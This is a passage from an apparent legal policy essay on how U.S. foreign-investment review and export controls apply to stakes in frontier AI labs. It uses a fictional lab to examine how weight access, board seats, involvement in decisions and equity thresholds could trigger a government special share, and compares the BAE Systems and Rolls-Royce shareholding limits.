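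The export rules are also more lenient about unused access. The Commerce Department explained in 2016 that merely potential access to technology is not a release, whereas a covered investment exists once the investor has the right to the information. A special share that used export control's definition of access would lose the advantage of being triggered by that right alone.

A foreign cloud company owns 3 percent of Tarn and stores the weights of Tarn's newest model in encrypted form, but only Tarn has the key. The Treasury addressed encryption in its rules on personal data. Commenters wanted it to consider only whether the American company could identify the people in a data set, but the Treasury refused, reasoning that protection does not reduce the risk if the foreign investor can undo it. By the same reasoning, whether the cloud company has access to the weights would depend on whether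 it can obtain the key.

That works for storage, but to run a model, ordinary chips need the weights in readable form in their memory, where an administrator with enough control over the machine could copy them. Some newer chips prevent even the machine's owner from reading the memory, although Tarn would have to trust that protection. The sensible rule would treat a host as having access unless the lab can show that the host's staff cannot read the weights either in storage or during use. Similarly, the January 2025 export rule would have let American developers store advanced weights abroad only under stringent security conditions, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*.

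Spoken information counts in the same way as written information. If Tarn's research director tells Serra Funda over lunch that a training run has finished, she has reported a milestone. If she adds that the run cost half as much as expected because the team changed the order of the data, she has described a technique. No compliance officer will be present, so the best time to control such conversations is when the parties write the investment contract. A right to "quarterly technical briefings" would give Serra Funda access from the start, whereas a right to briefings that "only set out the milestone achieved," as in the Treasury's example, would not. The contract cannot prevent a careless remark, but it makes clear that Serra Funda had no right to hear it.

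The classification of an early evaluation copy depends on what the investor receives. If the investor gets the weights two weeks before release so that it can adapt its chips to them, it has information necessary to produce the model. That information stays nonpublic after release, because customers get only an interface. If the investor instead gets to use the interface two weeks early, it sees nonpublic answers but nothing necessary to produce the model. Early use could still give it a commercial or military advantage, and a government concerned about this would need a trigger that covers any access to unreleased models.

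### What makes a technology critical

All of these results assume that Tarn's model is a critical technology. FIRRMA fixes the meaning of that term by reference to other laws. It covers:

- weapons and other items on the State Department's munitions list
- items on the Commerce Department's export control list, if the department controls them for certain reasons, such as national security, weapons proliferation or regional stability
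- nuclear equipment, materials and technology covered by two sets of nuclear export rules
- dangerous pathogens and toxins
- emerging and foundational technologies that the government controls under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018

Commenters asked the Treasury Department to narrow the definition, but the department replied that Congress had given it no discretion to do so. Changes in the other laws can expand or shrink CFIUS's power over investments in a lab even if the CFIUS rules stay the same.

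For most of the committee's history, no entry on the export control list specifically covered the weights of a general-purpose AI model. The Commerce Department added one in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, as part of its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* describes the entry, 4E091, as covering the unpublished weights of models trained with at least 10²⁶ computer operations. Exporters would need a license for every destination, and the department would normally refuse one outside a short list of allied countries.

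The department did not believe that any existing model met the conditions, but expected the most advanced ones to do so soon. Published weights were exempt, and so were closed weights less powerful than the best published ones. The rule measured power by the number of training operations, so whenever someone published the weights of a model trained with more operations, every closed model trained with fewer would drop off the list. This made sense for exports, since a foreign buyer could download the published model for free. But the number of operations is a rough guide to ability, and a closed model could lose its protection because of a less capable published model that had used more operations.

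The entry for weights did not necessarily cover the architecture or the surrounding code. The CFIUS definition would probably have protected them anyway, because it extends to information necessary to develop a listed technology even when that information has no entry of its own. It would have protected the training recipe for the same reason.

Developers had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule. Two days before that, the Trump administration announced in a press release that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it. The rule stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations, although many people took the announcement as the end of it, and the Harvard Law Review essay states that the department rescinded it in May 2025. In May 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, confirmed that the rule was still legally in effect.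 According to GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), the announcement of non-enforcement was itself a rule that the department should have sent to Congress. The law firm Pillsbury warned exporters that the government has five years to pursue violations, so a promise not to enforce the rule did not remove the risk.

The same technicality mattered for CFIUS. The weights entry was controlled for regional stability, one of the reasons for control that make a listed item a critical technology under FIRRMA, and that status does not depend on whether Commerce enforces the listing. On a natural reading, closed weights above the threshold were a critical technology for about 22 months, even though Commerce acted for most of that time as if the entry did not exist. CFIUS keeps its cases confidential, so it is unclear whether the committee ever relied on this.

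The Commerce Department formally withdrew the rule on 19 November 2026, in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), issued by the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the department's export controls. The new rule removed the entry for weights and a related provision for weights trained abroad on American chips, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). It instead tightened controls on the chips, including their remote use by Chinese companies through data centers in other countries. As of December 2026, a frontier model's weights are not a critical technology just because the model is very capable. A model built for a weapon may be a critical technology, because the munitions list covers it.

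### Eighteen days in June

The June 2026 restrictions on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 may briefly have made the two models critical technologies under FIRRMA. The Commerce Department cited two powers in its letter to Anthropic. One concerns exports that might reach foreign military intelligence services. The other, under a section of the Export Control Reform Act, allows interim controls on emerging and foundational technologies. FIRRMA's list of critical technologies includes those controlled under that section. A group of House members also understood the restrictions to rest on the emerging technology power (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026).

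The argument has weaknesses. The Treasury's rule covers emerging technologies that Commerce identifies in a separate rulemaking, and a private letter to one company is not a rulemaking. The statute also provides for several departments to identify such technologies together, but Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, told a House committee in July that the June action had received no interagency review and that none was required (S&P Global, 2026). Nobody had to settle the point, because Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, according to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (Gokkoyun, 2026).

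If a special share over Anthropic had protected only critical technologies, the company could not have known that month whether an investor's access to Fable 5 required consent. If it had planned a briefing for Tuesday, it could not have waited for a court to interpret an unpublished letter.

The episode also showed how hard it is to define whom a lab should protect its models from. The letter of 12 June applied to Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. A second letter on 26 June exempted those employees for Mythos 5, along with a list of trusted organizations and their foreign staff, according to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*.

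### Other ways to qualify as a sensitive business

A lab without a listed model can still be a TID US business if another of its products is on a control list, as Tarn's chip-design program is. A lab that designs its own advanced AI chips would also qualify, because those chips remain on the Commerce list. But the technology clause would then cover only the information needed to make the listed product. Serra Funda could receive all of Tarn's weights without receiving any information necessary to produce the chip-design program.

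Critical infrastructure is a less promising route. The regulation covers only a fixed list of systems and assets, such as large pipelines, and the Treasury rejected requests to add others, including communication equipment. An AI data center does not qualify simply because a lab trains its models there.

A lab with a popular chatbot is most likely to qualify because of the personal data it holds. A business qualifies if it has held certain kinds of identifiable data, such as data about health or financial distress, on more than one million people at any time in the previous twelve months. Commenters wanted to raise the threshold to five million and warned that strict data rules would hold back artificial intelligence, but the Treasury kept it at one million. People tell chatbots about their illnesses and debts, and Anthropic described Fable 5 as a model with hundreds of millions of users.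 A large consumer lab therefore probably meets the test if it can link conversations to particular people. A small lab can also meet it if it tailors a product to the staff of national security agencies.

However, the information trigger has no effect on a company that qualifies as a TID US business only through personal data, because the definition of technical information has clauses for infrastructure and critical technology but none for data companies. If Serra Funda bought 4 percent of such a chatbot company and received the complete weights of its best model, neither the weights nor the users' conversations would count as technical information. The deal would become a covered investment only if Serra Funda also got a board position or a part in substantive decisions, such as how the company uses its customers' data.

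So in late 2026 a foreign investor can buy a small stake in a frontier lab, receive its most valuable secret and remain outside the covered investment rule, as long as the investor has no board rights and takes no part in those decisions, and the lab's models aren't on any control list. Export controls might still apply to some transfers abroad, depending on the destination and the use. Even so, the gap is striking because Congress wrote the rule to catch small investments that give foreigners sensitive technology.

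### A separate list for the special share

A special share over a frontier lab needs its own definition of protected information. The CFIUS definition does not cover the weights of most frontier models today, and it would leave out security arrangements even if the Commerce Department listed those weights again. Using it would also tie the government's veto to decisions that officials make for other reasons. The department dropped the weights entry as part of a wider dispute over chip exports and American competitiveness, and it never had to consider what investors should learn about a lab.

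The Commerce Department would be an obvious choice to maintain a separate list, but its record is mixed. It was slow to identify the emerging technologies Congress asked for in 2018. It later listed model weights, stopped enforcing the listing within four months and took another 18 months to remove it. By contrast, in June 2026 it restricted two models with a letter that took effect immediately. It is also unclear whether the department wrote the November rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's own announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing it. In *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale saw this as evidence of a split within the government.

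The lab knows its own secrets best and would be the first to notice that a new training method mattered more than the weights. But it has a reason to keep the list short, because every entry makes it harder to raise money from suppliers. Government officials have the opposite incentive, because they may be blamed for a leak if they leave something out but will seldom hear about an investment that a long list discouraged.

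One reasonable arrangement would put the broad categories in the charter and the details in a schedule. The charter would name weights, unpublished training methods and security arrangements, so that protection would not lapse when an export rule changed. The schedule would list the models and kinds of test results that count. The lab would propose changes to the schedule, and the government would decide on them with advice from people who test models. The National Institute of Standards and Technology already has a center that tests models. The center judged in May 2026 that a leading Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, was about eight months behind the frontier, according to Mondaq's *Choosing Between U.S. And Chinese AI Models*.

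New entries on the schedule could be temporary at first. Mayer Brown suggests that Commerce might put models in a holding category for items without a permanent place on the export list, where entries lapse after a year unless the department renews them. If the schedule worked the same way, the government could add a new kind of secret within days but would have to justify keeping it there. Older secrets may also become public. If a training method that Tarn kept secret in 2024 is in textbooks by 2027, the public domain exception should release it without anyone having to amend the schedule.

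## Board positions and involvement in decisions as triggers

An investor can learn a great deal about an AI lab without receiving technical information as CFIUS defines it. The board of Tarn Labs sees unpublished test results, reports of security failures and plans for buying chips, most of which fall outside the definition. An investor who attends board meetings hears all of this and may also influence what the lab does next.

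The covered investment rule therefore has two more triggers, one for board positions and one for involvement in decisions. The Treasury Department's *Determination and Temporary Provisions Pertaining to a Pilot Program* (2018), which put part of the new law into effect early, explained that foreign investors could affect a company's decisions about the use, development, acquisition or release of critical technology without holding a controlling interest.

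### A seat, an observer or a nomination

Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Covered investment* section, the board trigger applies if the investor gets a seat on the board of directors or an "equivalent governing body," or the right to send an observer or nominate someone for a position. The statute lists the same rights, according to CustomsMobile, so the Treasury could not have left observers out. The company must be a TID US business, but the board position need not relate to the sensitive part of its work.

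A board observer usually receives the directors' papers, attends their meetings and may speak, but has no vote. Suppose the papers for one meeting at Tarn contain the budget for the next training run, a draft contract with a cloud company, a report that a contractor copied files without permission, and tests showing that the new model can find flaws in banking software. An observer who works for a chip maker would learn how many chips Tarn will want and what a competitor has offered to charge, even though nobody needs any of the information in these papers to build Tarn's chip-design program, or even the model.

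The observer can also influence the decision. Boards tend to settle matters in discussion and vote when the outcome is already clear, so the right to speak can matter nearly as much as a vote. Directors have a reason to listen if the observer's employer may invest in the next funding round. An observer is also freer than a director, because directors owe legal duties to the company and its shareholders, while an observer generally owes only what the contract requires.

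Companies often reserve the right to send observers out of the room when the board takes legal advice or discusses a conflict of interest. That makes no difference under the CFIUS rule, because the right to observe is enough to trigger it. A special share could be more flexible. The government could quickly approve an observer whose contract excludes them from discussions of security and unreleased models, and look more closely at one without such limits.

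It should also find out who reads the observer's notes. In one example in the Treasury Department's final rule, an exempt investor from an allied country buys 4 percent of a sensitive business. A shareholder that owns only 3 percent of that investor is not exempt, and the terms give both of them the business's technical information. The deal is a covered investment because of the shareholder. The example concerns technical information, but board papers can reach an investor's shareholders in the same way.

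A right to nominate a board member counts even if the other shareholders can reject the candidate and the candidate has no connection to the investor. Read literally, this rule could cover far too much, because at many public companies any shareholder who follows the procedure may propose a director. The regulation's examples suggest a narrower reading. In one, a foreign company buys 7 percent of a sensitive business on the open market, solely as a passive investment, and this is not a covered investment. The right to nominate must therefore be one that the investor negotiated and ordinary shareholders lack. A special share should state this limit expressly.

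An investor with a board seat cannot claim to be passive. The older control rule exempts purchases of up to 10 percent made solely for passive investment, but in the Treasury's example, a buyer with 5 percent and one of eleven board seats loses that exemption. Losing it does not necessarily mean the buyer has control, so the committee would have to look at what else the buyer received.

Buying more shares later does not set off the board trigger again. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Transactions that are not covered investments* section describes an investor with a 4 percent stake and a board observer seat, whose deal the committee has already cleared. A year later, the investor buys another 5 percent and gets no new rights. The second purchase is not a covered investment, although the company's directors might well listen more closely to an observer whose employer owned 9 percent. If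 the second purchase came with a right to appoint a director, it would need a new assessment.

A special share that also applied to Americans would cover many more board seats, because venture capital firms routinely ask for them. The government could keep the work manageable by approving the right to a seat once and requiring only notice when the investor replaces the person who holds it. It could then object to a particular replacement, such as an employee of a competing lab, without reviewing the whole investment again.

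### Which bodies govern a lab

The regulation does not define "equivalent governing body." The phrase plainly covers companies that have managers or partners instead of directors, but some AI labs have more unusual structures. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation appoints the directors of OpenAI's business, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects directors at Anthropic. Labs also have committees and outside advisers with varying authority over safety and research.

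The Code of Federal Regulations' *Specific clarification for investment funds* suggests a way to classify these bodies. Its test is whether an advisory board, whatever its name, can approve, reject or otherwise control the fund's decisions, and whether the foreign member receives technical information through it. A power to waive conflicts of interest does not normally count as control. A board that only offers industry expertise does not make the investment a covered one if the other conditions hold.

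**A nonprofit parent's board.** Suppose a nonprofit, the Tarn Foundation, can appoint and dismiss all of Tarn's directors and stop the release of a model. Nobody can buy shares in a nonprofit, so an investor would buy shares in Tarn and receive a seat on the foundation's board in the same deal. The foundation's board should count as an equivalent governing body because it can overrule Tarn's board, even though on a narrow reading the investor has no position on any governing body of the company it invested in. It would not count if the foundation merely owned some shares and spent the dividends on scholarships, because its board would not govern Tarn.

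The trustees of a trust that elects Tarn's directors may never see Tarn's budget or discuss a model, but they choose the people who do. An investor with the right to name one of five trustees cannot put anyone on Tarn's board alone, so it does not clearly have a right to nominate a director. Yet if the trust elects most of the board, a fifth of the trust's votes could give the investor more influence than a single board nomination. The trust should count for the trigger if it can elect or remove a majority of the board. Whether a trust that elects one director out of nine should count is less obvious, and the charter should settle it in advance.

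If Tarn's board has given a safety committee the final say on whether a model is safe to release, the committee is exercising the board's authority and should count as a governing body. A committee of managers that makes the same decision is harder to call a governing body. Membership would still be involvement in decisions under the separate trigger, but only if the model is a critical technology, which at present it probably isn't. The classification matters because the board trigger has no such condition. If the committee is a governing body, a seat on it is enough to make the investment covered, because Tarn's chip-design program makes the company a sensitive business. Otherwise, an investor could help decide when Tarn releases its most powerful model without making a covered investment.

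Tarn has a technical advisory group with no governing power. Its six outside experts visit twice a year and comment on Tarn's research plans, and Tarn can ignore their comments. The comparison with a fund's advisory board is only partly reassuring, because that board advises a fund that owns shares in the company, while Tarn's group advises the company itself. An investor's expert in the group may receive technical information, and advising a decisionmaker about a critical technology is one of the listed forms of involvement.

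The terms of a special share could avoid most of these disputes by defining a governing body as any body that can appoint or remove a majority of the directors, overrule the board, or approve or delay the release of a model. The company could then not escape the trigger by moving a power from its board to a body with a different name.

### What counts as involvement

The Code of Federal Regulations defines involvement as "the right or ability to participate, whether or not exercised." It lists five forms:

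- providing input into a final decision
- consulting with a decisionmaker or giving them advice
- using special approval or veto rights
- sitting on a committee that has authority to decide
- advising on the appointment of officers, or selecting employees, who take part in substantive decisions

These are examples, so other forms of participation may count too. The last example could affect ordinary venture capital investors, who often help young companies find executives. The right to comment on candidates for Tarn's head of research may be enough to count as involvement in Tarn's decisions.

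The investor must be involved in substantive decisionmaking, the process for deciding significant matters. The regulation, reproduced by FindLaw, lists nine kinds of matter. The Tarn examples are invented.

| Kind of matter | Example at Tarn |
|---|---|
| Prices, sales and specific contracts | Whether to license the chip-design program to a particular chip maker |
| Supply arrangements | Which cloud company provides the chips for the next training run |
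| Strategy and business development | Whether to sell copies of a model or only access to it |
| Research and development, including location and budget | How to divide computing power among research teams |
| Manufacturing locations | Where a contractor makes Tarn's own chips |
| Access to sensitive technology, information, infrastructure or data | Which partners may store the model weights |
| Physical and cyber security | Which employees may copy the weights |
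| Handling of sensitive personal data | How long Tarn keeps users' conversations |
| Strategic partnerships | Whether to build a data center with a foreign state fund |

Strictly administrative decisions do not count. Choosing a payroll company or a date for the annual meeting would presumably be administrative. Deciding who gets an access badge is a decision about security if the badge opens the room where Tarn stores its weights, even though it may look just as routine.

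For an investment to be covered, the decision must also concern the sensitive part of the business. In a critical technology company, that means the use, development, acquisition or release of the technology. A say over menu prices in Tarn's café would not count, because those prices have nothing to do with the chip-design program.

The regulation illustrates this with a container terminal at a strategic seaport. A foreign company buys 4 percent of the terminal's operator and can approve or reject the terminal's customers. That is involvement in a substantive decision, because it affects how the terminal operates. In a second version, the investor chooses whether to claim certain tax credits connected with the terminal on its own tax return, which would prevent the operator from claiming them. The choice may cost the operator a lot of money, but it does not affect which ships the terminal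 serves, so the investment is not covered on those facts.

The amount of money at stake is therefore a poor guide to whether a right should be a trigger. An investor in Tarn could negotiate the right to a valuable tax credit without affecting the company's models, but could use the right to reject a customer who pays very little to keep a competitor from using the chip-design program.

Decisions about contracts also count, even though the contracts themselves fall outside the rule. If a foreign shareholder has the right to help Tarn choose who may license its program, the shareholder's investment is covered.

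### From a vote to a veto

Involvement "through voting of shares" does not count. Without this exclusion, buying one voting share in a sensitive company could count as taking part in its decisions, and the rule would cover almost every foreign purchase of such stock. The exclusion applies only to the involvement trigger, so an investor with enough votes may still have control, and one with a negotiated board position still meets the board trigger.

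Hanmaru, a fictional South Korean chip maker, buys 5 percent of Tarn's ordinary shares and gets no other rights. It votes against a plan to license Tarn's chip-design program to a competitor. The plan passes, but even if Hanmaru's votes had blocked it, casting them would not have been involvement for CFIUS purposes.

The following year, Hanmaru buys another 1 percent, and this time Tarn promises to consult Hanmaru before licensing the program to anyone else. The purchase is still a covered investment, even though Tarn can sign the license over Hanmaru's objections. The Treasury gives an almost identical example, in which a 4 percent investor has a right to be consulted about licensing a critical technology.

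A right to be consulted can matter even though it cannot stop a decision. Hanmaru would learn which competitors wanted the program and when, and could then offer Tarn a better deal or approach the competitor first. A consultation right can also slow a decision, particularly if Tarn has to answer Hanmaru's objections in writing.

Hanmaru then obtains the right to approve every customer for the program. This special approval right is clearly involvement, but less clearly control. The port investor can reject customers, and the regulation treats its stake as non-controlling. But under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Control* section, an investor with 7 percent and the right to terminate significant contracts has control. Rejecting customers can have much the same effect as terminating contracts if the company has only a few large customers. The committee would probably ask how important the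 licenses were to Tarn as a whole.

If Hanmaru finally gains a veto over Tarn's budget and the dismissal of Tarn's chief executive, it controls Tarn. A special share could require consent at every stage from consultation onward, so the drafters would not need to determine exactly when approval becomes control.

Ordinary minority protections are hard to place on this scale. Under the control rule, they do not by themselves confer control, but they might still amount to involvement. A right to buy more shares to keep one's percentage plainly concerns the investor's money. But a right to block the sale of all Tarn's assets also gives the investor a veto over who gets the chip-design program. The better view is that this right protects the value of the investment and gives the investor no part in running the business, but a cautious lawyer might not rely on that view. The terms of a special share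 could list the protections that need no consent and limit the veto over asset sales to sales of substantially the whole company.

The voting exclusion also has a loophole. Suppose Tarn creates a special class of shares, gives all of them to Hanmaru, and changes its charter so that no license is valid unless the class votes in favor. Hanmaru can then veto any license by voting its shares. When commenters asked whether "voting interest" included consent, veto and other special rights, the Treasury Department left the definition unchanged. The listed reference to "special approval or veto rights" supports treating Hanmaru's vote as involvement, but Hanmaru could argue that the exclusion covers it. Government golden shares often work through class votes, so the drafters of one should recognize the device. They could limit the exclusion to votes that all ordinary shareholders cast on the same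 terms.

### Testing the trigger on an AI lab

Under the CFIUS rules, involvement in the decisions in this part would be a trigger only if Tarn's newest model were a critical technology. A special share could instead protect the model directly, and the same forms of involvement in decisions about it would then be triggers.

**Release dates.** Tarn tells Hanmaru six weeks in advance when it will release a new model, so that Hanmaru can prepare its chips. This notice gives Hanmaru no part in the decision. If Hanmaru can ask for a postponement and Tarn must consider the request, Hanmaru has input. It could use this input to keep the model from other chip makers' customers for a month, or to press Tarn to release the model before finishing its safety tests. Launching a model through an interface may not "release" the technology, but it is a decision about how Tarn uses the technology.

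Tarn has 100,000 chips and divides them among training, testing and serving customers. A committee reviews the division every month, and Hanmaru has a seat on it. If the committee moves 10,000 chips from testing to training, Tarn may finish its next model sooner but know less about it. The regulation's list of decisions includes research budgets, and chips are a large part of an AI lab's research budget, so Hanmaru's seat counts as involvement. A supplier that only decides which broken chips to replace is not involved in this sense, because that is maintenance.

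The list of substantive matters includes the storage and protection of critical technology. Before the 2018 changes, some minority investors had gained a say over how companies stored technical information and their cybersecurity protocols, according to remarks published by openparliament.ca, a website that follows Canada's Parliament. The speaker cited this as part of the reason for the wider power.

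The covered investment rule refers to decisions about the use, release and "safekeeping" of personal data, but it omits safekeeping for critical technology. A lawyer could argue that a decision about locks and passwords is about protecting a technology, not using or releasing it. That argument is weak because the list of substantive matters includes security, and a special share could remove it by adding "safekeeping" for critical technology.

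Some outside influence over security is unavoidable. A cloud company that stores Tarn's weights must decide who enters its own buildings. A right to relax Tarn's rules would be more worrying, for example if the company could insist that its engineers keep administrator accounts after an installation. The government could approve standard security duties in advance and require consent when a partner gains the power to weaken Tarn's protections.

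**Research priorities.** Hanmaru's engineers meet Tarn's research director every quarter and rank the projects they want Tarn to pursue. If Tarn has promised to consider the ranking, Hanmaru has input even if its ranking is poor. A joint project is a harder case, because a company that pays for research expects some say in it. The CFIUS text does not exempt projects that the investor funds. A special share could let an investor direct a project it funds without consent, as long as the investor had no say over the rest of Tarn's research and received no protected information.

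### Customers also shape research

A bank that spends $200 million a year on Tarn's models complains that they make mistakes in long spreadsheets, and Tarn moves twelve researchers to the problem. The bank has never bought a share in Tarn, but it has changed Tarn's research more than Hanmaru has in four quarterly meetings. Critics of the involvement trigger could fairly ask why Hanmaru needs permission to make suggestions when the bank does not.

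They could also point to the words "right or ability to participate." A right is usually in a contract, but almost any large customer or shareholder has some ability to get a meeting. If the bank bought 1 percent of Tarn, Tarn would have to decide whether the bank's complaint about spreadsheets was still a customer request or had become investor input. A company that needed permission before giving anyone such influence might avoid talking to its investors.

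The CFIUS rule depends on whether an investor participates in the decision process, not on how much it affects the outcome. The bank tells Tarn what it wants, and Tarn alone decides how to respond, whereas Hanmaru has a place in the process where Tarn compares the bank's request with everyone else's. The involvement must also come from the investment. A bank that was already Tarn's largest customer before it bought any shares can argue that its influence comes from its spending, though that argument would be less convincing if it acquired the shares and a new customer contract on the same day.

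That reply is enough for most customers, but it leaves the word "ability" vague. A special share could drop the word and refer only to written rights to be consulted, give or withhold approval, sit on a committee, or help choose senior staff. The charter would treat unwritten promises and side letters as written rights, because otherwise the parties would have a reason to keep important terms out of the formal agreement.

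Extending this trigger to contracts that involve no shares would revive much of the problem. Requiring consent when Tarn gives its weights to an outside company is much easier to justify than requiring it whenever a customer has a contractual right to comment on a product. For companies that own no shares, the drafters could limit the involvement trigger to approval and veto rights over releases, security and access to weights, and exclude consultation.

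Some influence doesn't depend on written rights. In its 2019 proposal, the Treasury Department observed that the foreign investor closest to a business can often influence it through operations as well as formal governance. Treasury was explaining which deals must be filed, but the point applies well to AI labs. If Hanmaru supplied most of Tarn's chips, Tarn's managers would ask for its opinion on the research budget, or guess it, even if no clause entitled Hanmaru to comment. No list of written rights would cover that relationship, but a threshold based on the size of Hanmaru's stake might, if the stake was large enough.

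## Equity thresholds and tests that combine them with access

An equity threshold does not require a list of the rights that trigger a veto. If Tarn's charter requires the government's consent before anyone acquires more than 10 percent of the votes, a chip maker that wants 12 percent needs that consent, regardless of its supply contract or how much Tarn's managers already defer to it. The threshold also covers a majority buyer who asks for neither information nor a board seat.

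### What a share register can settle

An equity threshold is easier to apply than an access-based trigger. Every company keeps a register of its shareholders and their holdings, so calculating an investor's percentage takes simple division. An access-based trigger requires someone to decide, for example, whether a briefing described a technique or only a milestone, and competent lawyers may disagree about the answer.

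An equity threshold can be applied without finding out what information anyone obtained informally. A buyer usually knows how many shares it has agreed to buy, so both sides can tell before signing whether they need consent. If the buyer goes ahead without consent, Tarn can refuse to register the transfer, and the buyer cannot vote.

Percentage thresholds also limit the government's discretion. An official who dislikes an investor can interpret a word like "involvement" broadly, but cannot count a 9 percent stake as 11 percent. Thresholds also work for shares bought on the stock market, where a buyer can build up a large stake without negotiating with the company, so the government has no contract to review.

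These advantages are real, but they depend on a clear answer to what the percentage measures.

### A percentage of what?

Rolls-Royce, the British engine maker in which the government holds a special share, had three classes of shares at the end of 2025, according to its *Voting Rights and Capital* (2026). A share's nominal value is the face value the company gives it when creating it, and has little to do with the market price.

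| Class | Number of shares | Total nominal value | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 20p each | 8,443,808,552 (28 percent) | £1.69 billion (99 percent) | All |
| Preference, 0.1p each | 21,306,466,168 (72 percent) | £21.3 million (1 percent) | None |
| Special, £1 | 1 | £1 | None |

An investor who bought every preference share would hold 72 percent of the company's shares but only about 1 percent of its nominal capital and no votes. A charter that set the threshold at "25 percent of the shares" without specifying whether that meant share count, capital or votes would invite a lawsuit.

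Measuring a stake by its votes suits a government that worries about who runs the company, but it ignores non-voting shares. A cloud company could provide 40 percent of Tarn's capital in return for non-voting stock, and its stake would count as zero. Tarn's managers would still listen to the cloud company, because they would need its money again the following year.

Some shares carry extra votes. Suppose Tarn has a billion shares. The founders hold 100 million with ten votes each, and other investors hold 900 million with one vote each, so the founders own 10 percent of the company and cast 53 percent of the votes. A foreign buyer who acquired half the founders' shares, with their extra votes intact, would have 5 percent of the shares and 26 percent of the votes. The deal would meet a 25 percent threshold based on votes but not one based on shares.

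Many charters convert high-vote shares into ordinary ones when the holder sells them. The buyer then gets only about 3 percent of the votes, but the total falls from 1.9 billion to 1.45 billion, so everyone else's percentage rises. A pension fund with 250 million ordinary shares would go from 13 percent of the votes to 17 percent, crossing a 15 percent threshold without buying anything and perhaps without knowing about the sale. A share buyback also raises the remaining holders' percentages. The charter therefore has to specify whether a holder can cross the threshold without doing anything.

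Convertible loans make it harder to know the percentage in advance. Suppose each of Tarn's billion shares has one vote, and a chip maker lends Tarn $5 billion that will convert into shares at a 20 percent discount to the price in the next funding round. If that price is $20, the chip maker pays $16 a share and gets 312.5 million shares, or 23.8 percent of the enlarged company, leaving aside any shares Tarn sells in the round. If the price is $15, it pays $12 a share and gets 29.4 percent. Its stake exceeds 25 percent if the price is below $18.75, and neither side can predict whether that will happen when they sign the loan.

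Drafters sometimes try to solve this by counting every convertible instrument as if it had already converted, but that reduces every other holder's percentage. A shareholder with 26 percent of Tarn today would have 19.8 percent on that count, and would fall below the threshold because someone else had made a loan. A better method is to count the holder's own conversion rights and ignore everyone else's. American securities law does this in its rules on reporting large holdings, for rights the investor can use within 60 days.

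Dilution also lowers a holder's percentage while its rights stay the same. Suppose the chip maker had bought 26 percent of Tarn early on, with the government's consent, and received a board seat. In each of the next three funding rounds, Tarn issues new shares equal to 15 percent of the enlarged company, and the chip maker buys none. (OpenAI's round of March 2026 was about this size, if the reported valuation included the new money.) The chip maker's stake falls to 16 percent. It keeps its board seat and technical briefings, and it could now negotiate for a copy of the weights, or raise its stake to as much as 25 percent, without the government's consent.

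Lastly, a contract can give a small shareholder a lot of power over a company. A chip maker that owns 4 percent of Tarn, supplies 80 percent of its chips and can cancel on 90 days' notice has more power over Tarn than a pension fund that owns 26 percent. The government could lower the threshold to 3 percent, but that would also catch index funds, which often own several percent of a large listed company and invest only for the return. No equity threshold can catch the chip maker and exempt the pension fund, because the chip maker's power comes from its supply contract.

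### The limits at BAE Systems and Rolls-Royce

The British government holds special shares in Rolls-Royce and the arms manufacturer BAE Systems. Both companies' articles of association, the British equivalent of a charter and bylaws, limit any single foreign investor to about 15 percent of the votes.

BAE Systems enforces its own ban on large foreign shareholdings, and the government does not decide individual cases. Under the company's *Articles of Association* (2025), anyone registering as a shareholder must normally declare whether the shares are foreign-held. If the directors believe that a foreign person has an interest in shares carrying more than 15 percent of the votes, they must order the holder to sell the excess. The holder has 21 days to sell, or longer if the directors think that reasonable, and cannot vote the shares named in the order in the meantime. If the holder does not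 sell, the directors arrange the sale at the best price they can reasonably get and pay the holder the proceeds without interest.

The special share prevents shareholders from amending or removing the foreign limit without the government's written consent. The directors and the government can agree on regulations that relax the limit, for example for a particular investor, but they cannot set a limit below 15 percent.

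Rolls-Royce's *Articles of Association* (2022) are similar to BAE's, but they bar a foreign investor from holding exactly 15 percent, which BAE allows. Based on the share count at the end of 2025, the smallest prohibited holding was 1,266,571,283 ordinary shares. If Rolls-Royce orders an investor to sell, the investor's votes pass to the chairman of the meeting, who can cast them as he likes.

A larger difference is in how the two companies decide whether a British company counts as foreign. BAE treats it as foreign if a third of its directors are foreign or if foreigners hold more than 30 percent of its votes. Rolls-Royce's articles join the same two conditions with "and." A London investment company with four foreigners on a board of ten and only British shareholders would therefore be foreign at BAE and, on a literal reading, British at Rolls-Royce.

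Even these limits involve some judgment about facts. A director counts toward BAE's one-third test if he is "accustomed to act" on a foreigner's suggestions, which no register records. An agreement to influence how someone else votes counts as an interest in that person's shares, and an informal understanding can count too if both sides have committed themselves to it. If reasonable enquiries do not reveal whether a person has an interest in shares, BAE's directors can treat that person as having one. Their decisions are final, and they do not have to give reasons. This makes the rule quick to enforce but leaves an investor little recourse if he thinks the directors have miscounted.

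Shares that currently carry no vote do not normally count toward either company's limit, although each board can include some of them. A foreign investor could therefore hold a large non-voting stake in either one.

Until 2002, BAE also had a limit on total foreign ownership, which barred foreigners from together holding more than 49.5 percent of its shares. The government agreed to abolish that limit but keep the 15 percent limit on any single foreign investor or group acting in concert, according to BAE Systems (2002). Since then, four unrelated foreign investors could together own 60 percent of the company, with 15 percent each, as long as they did not coordinate. A total limit is hard to run at a listed company because one investor's purchase can force another to sell.

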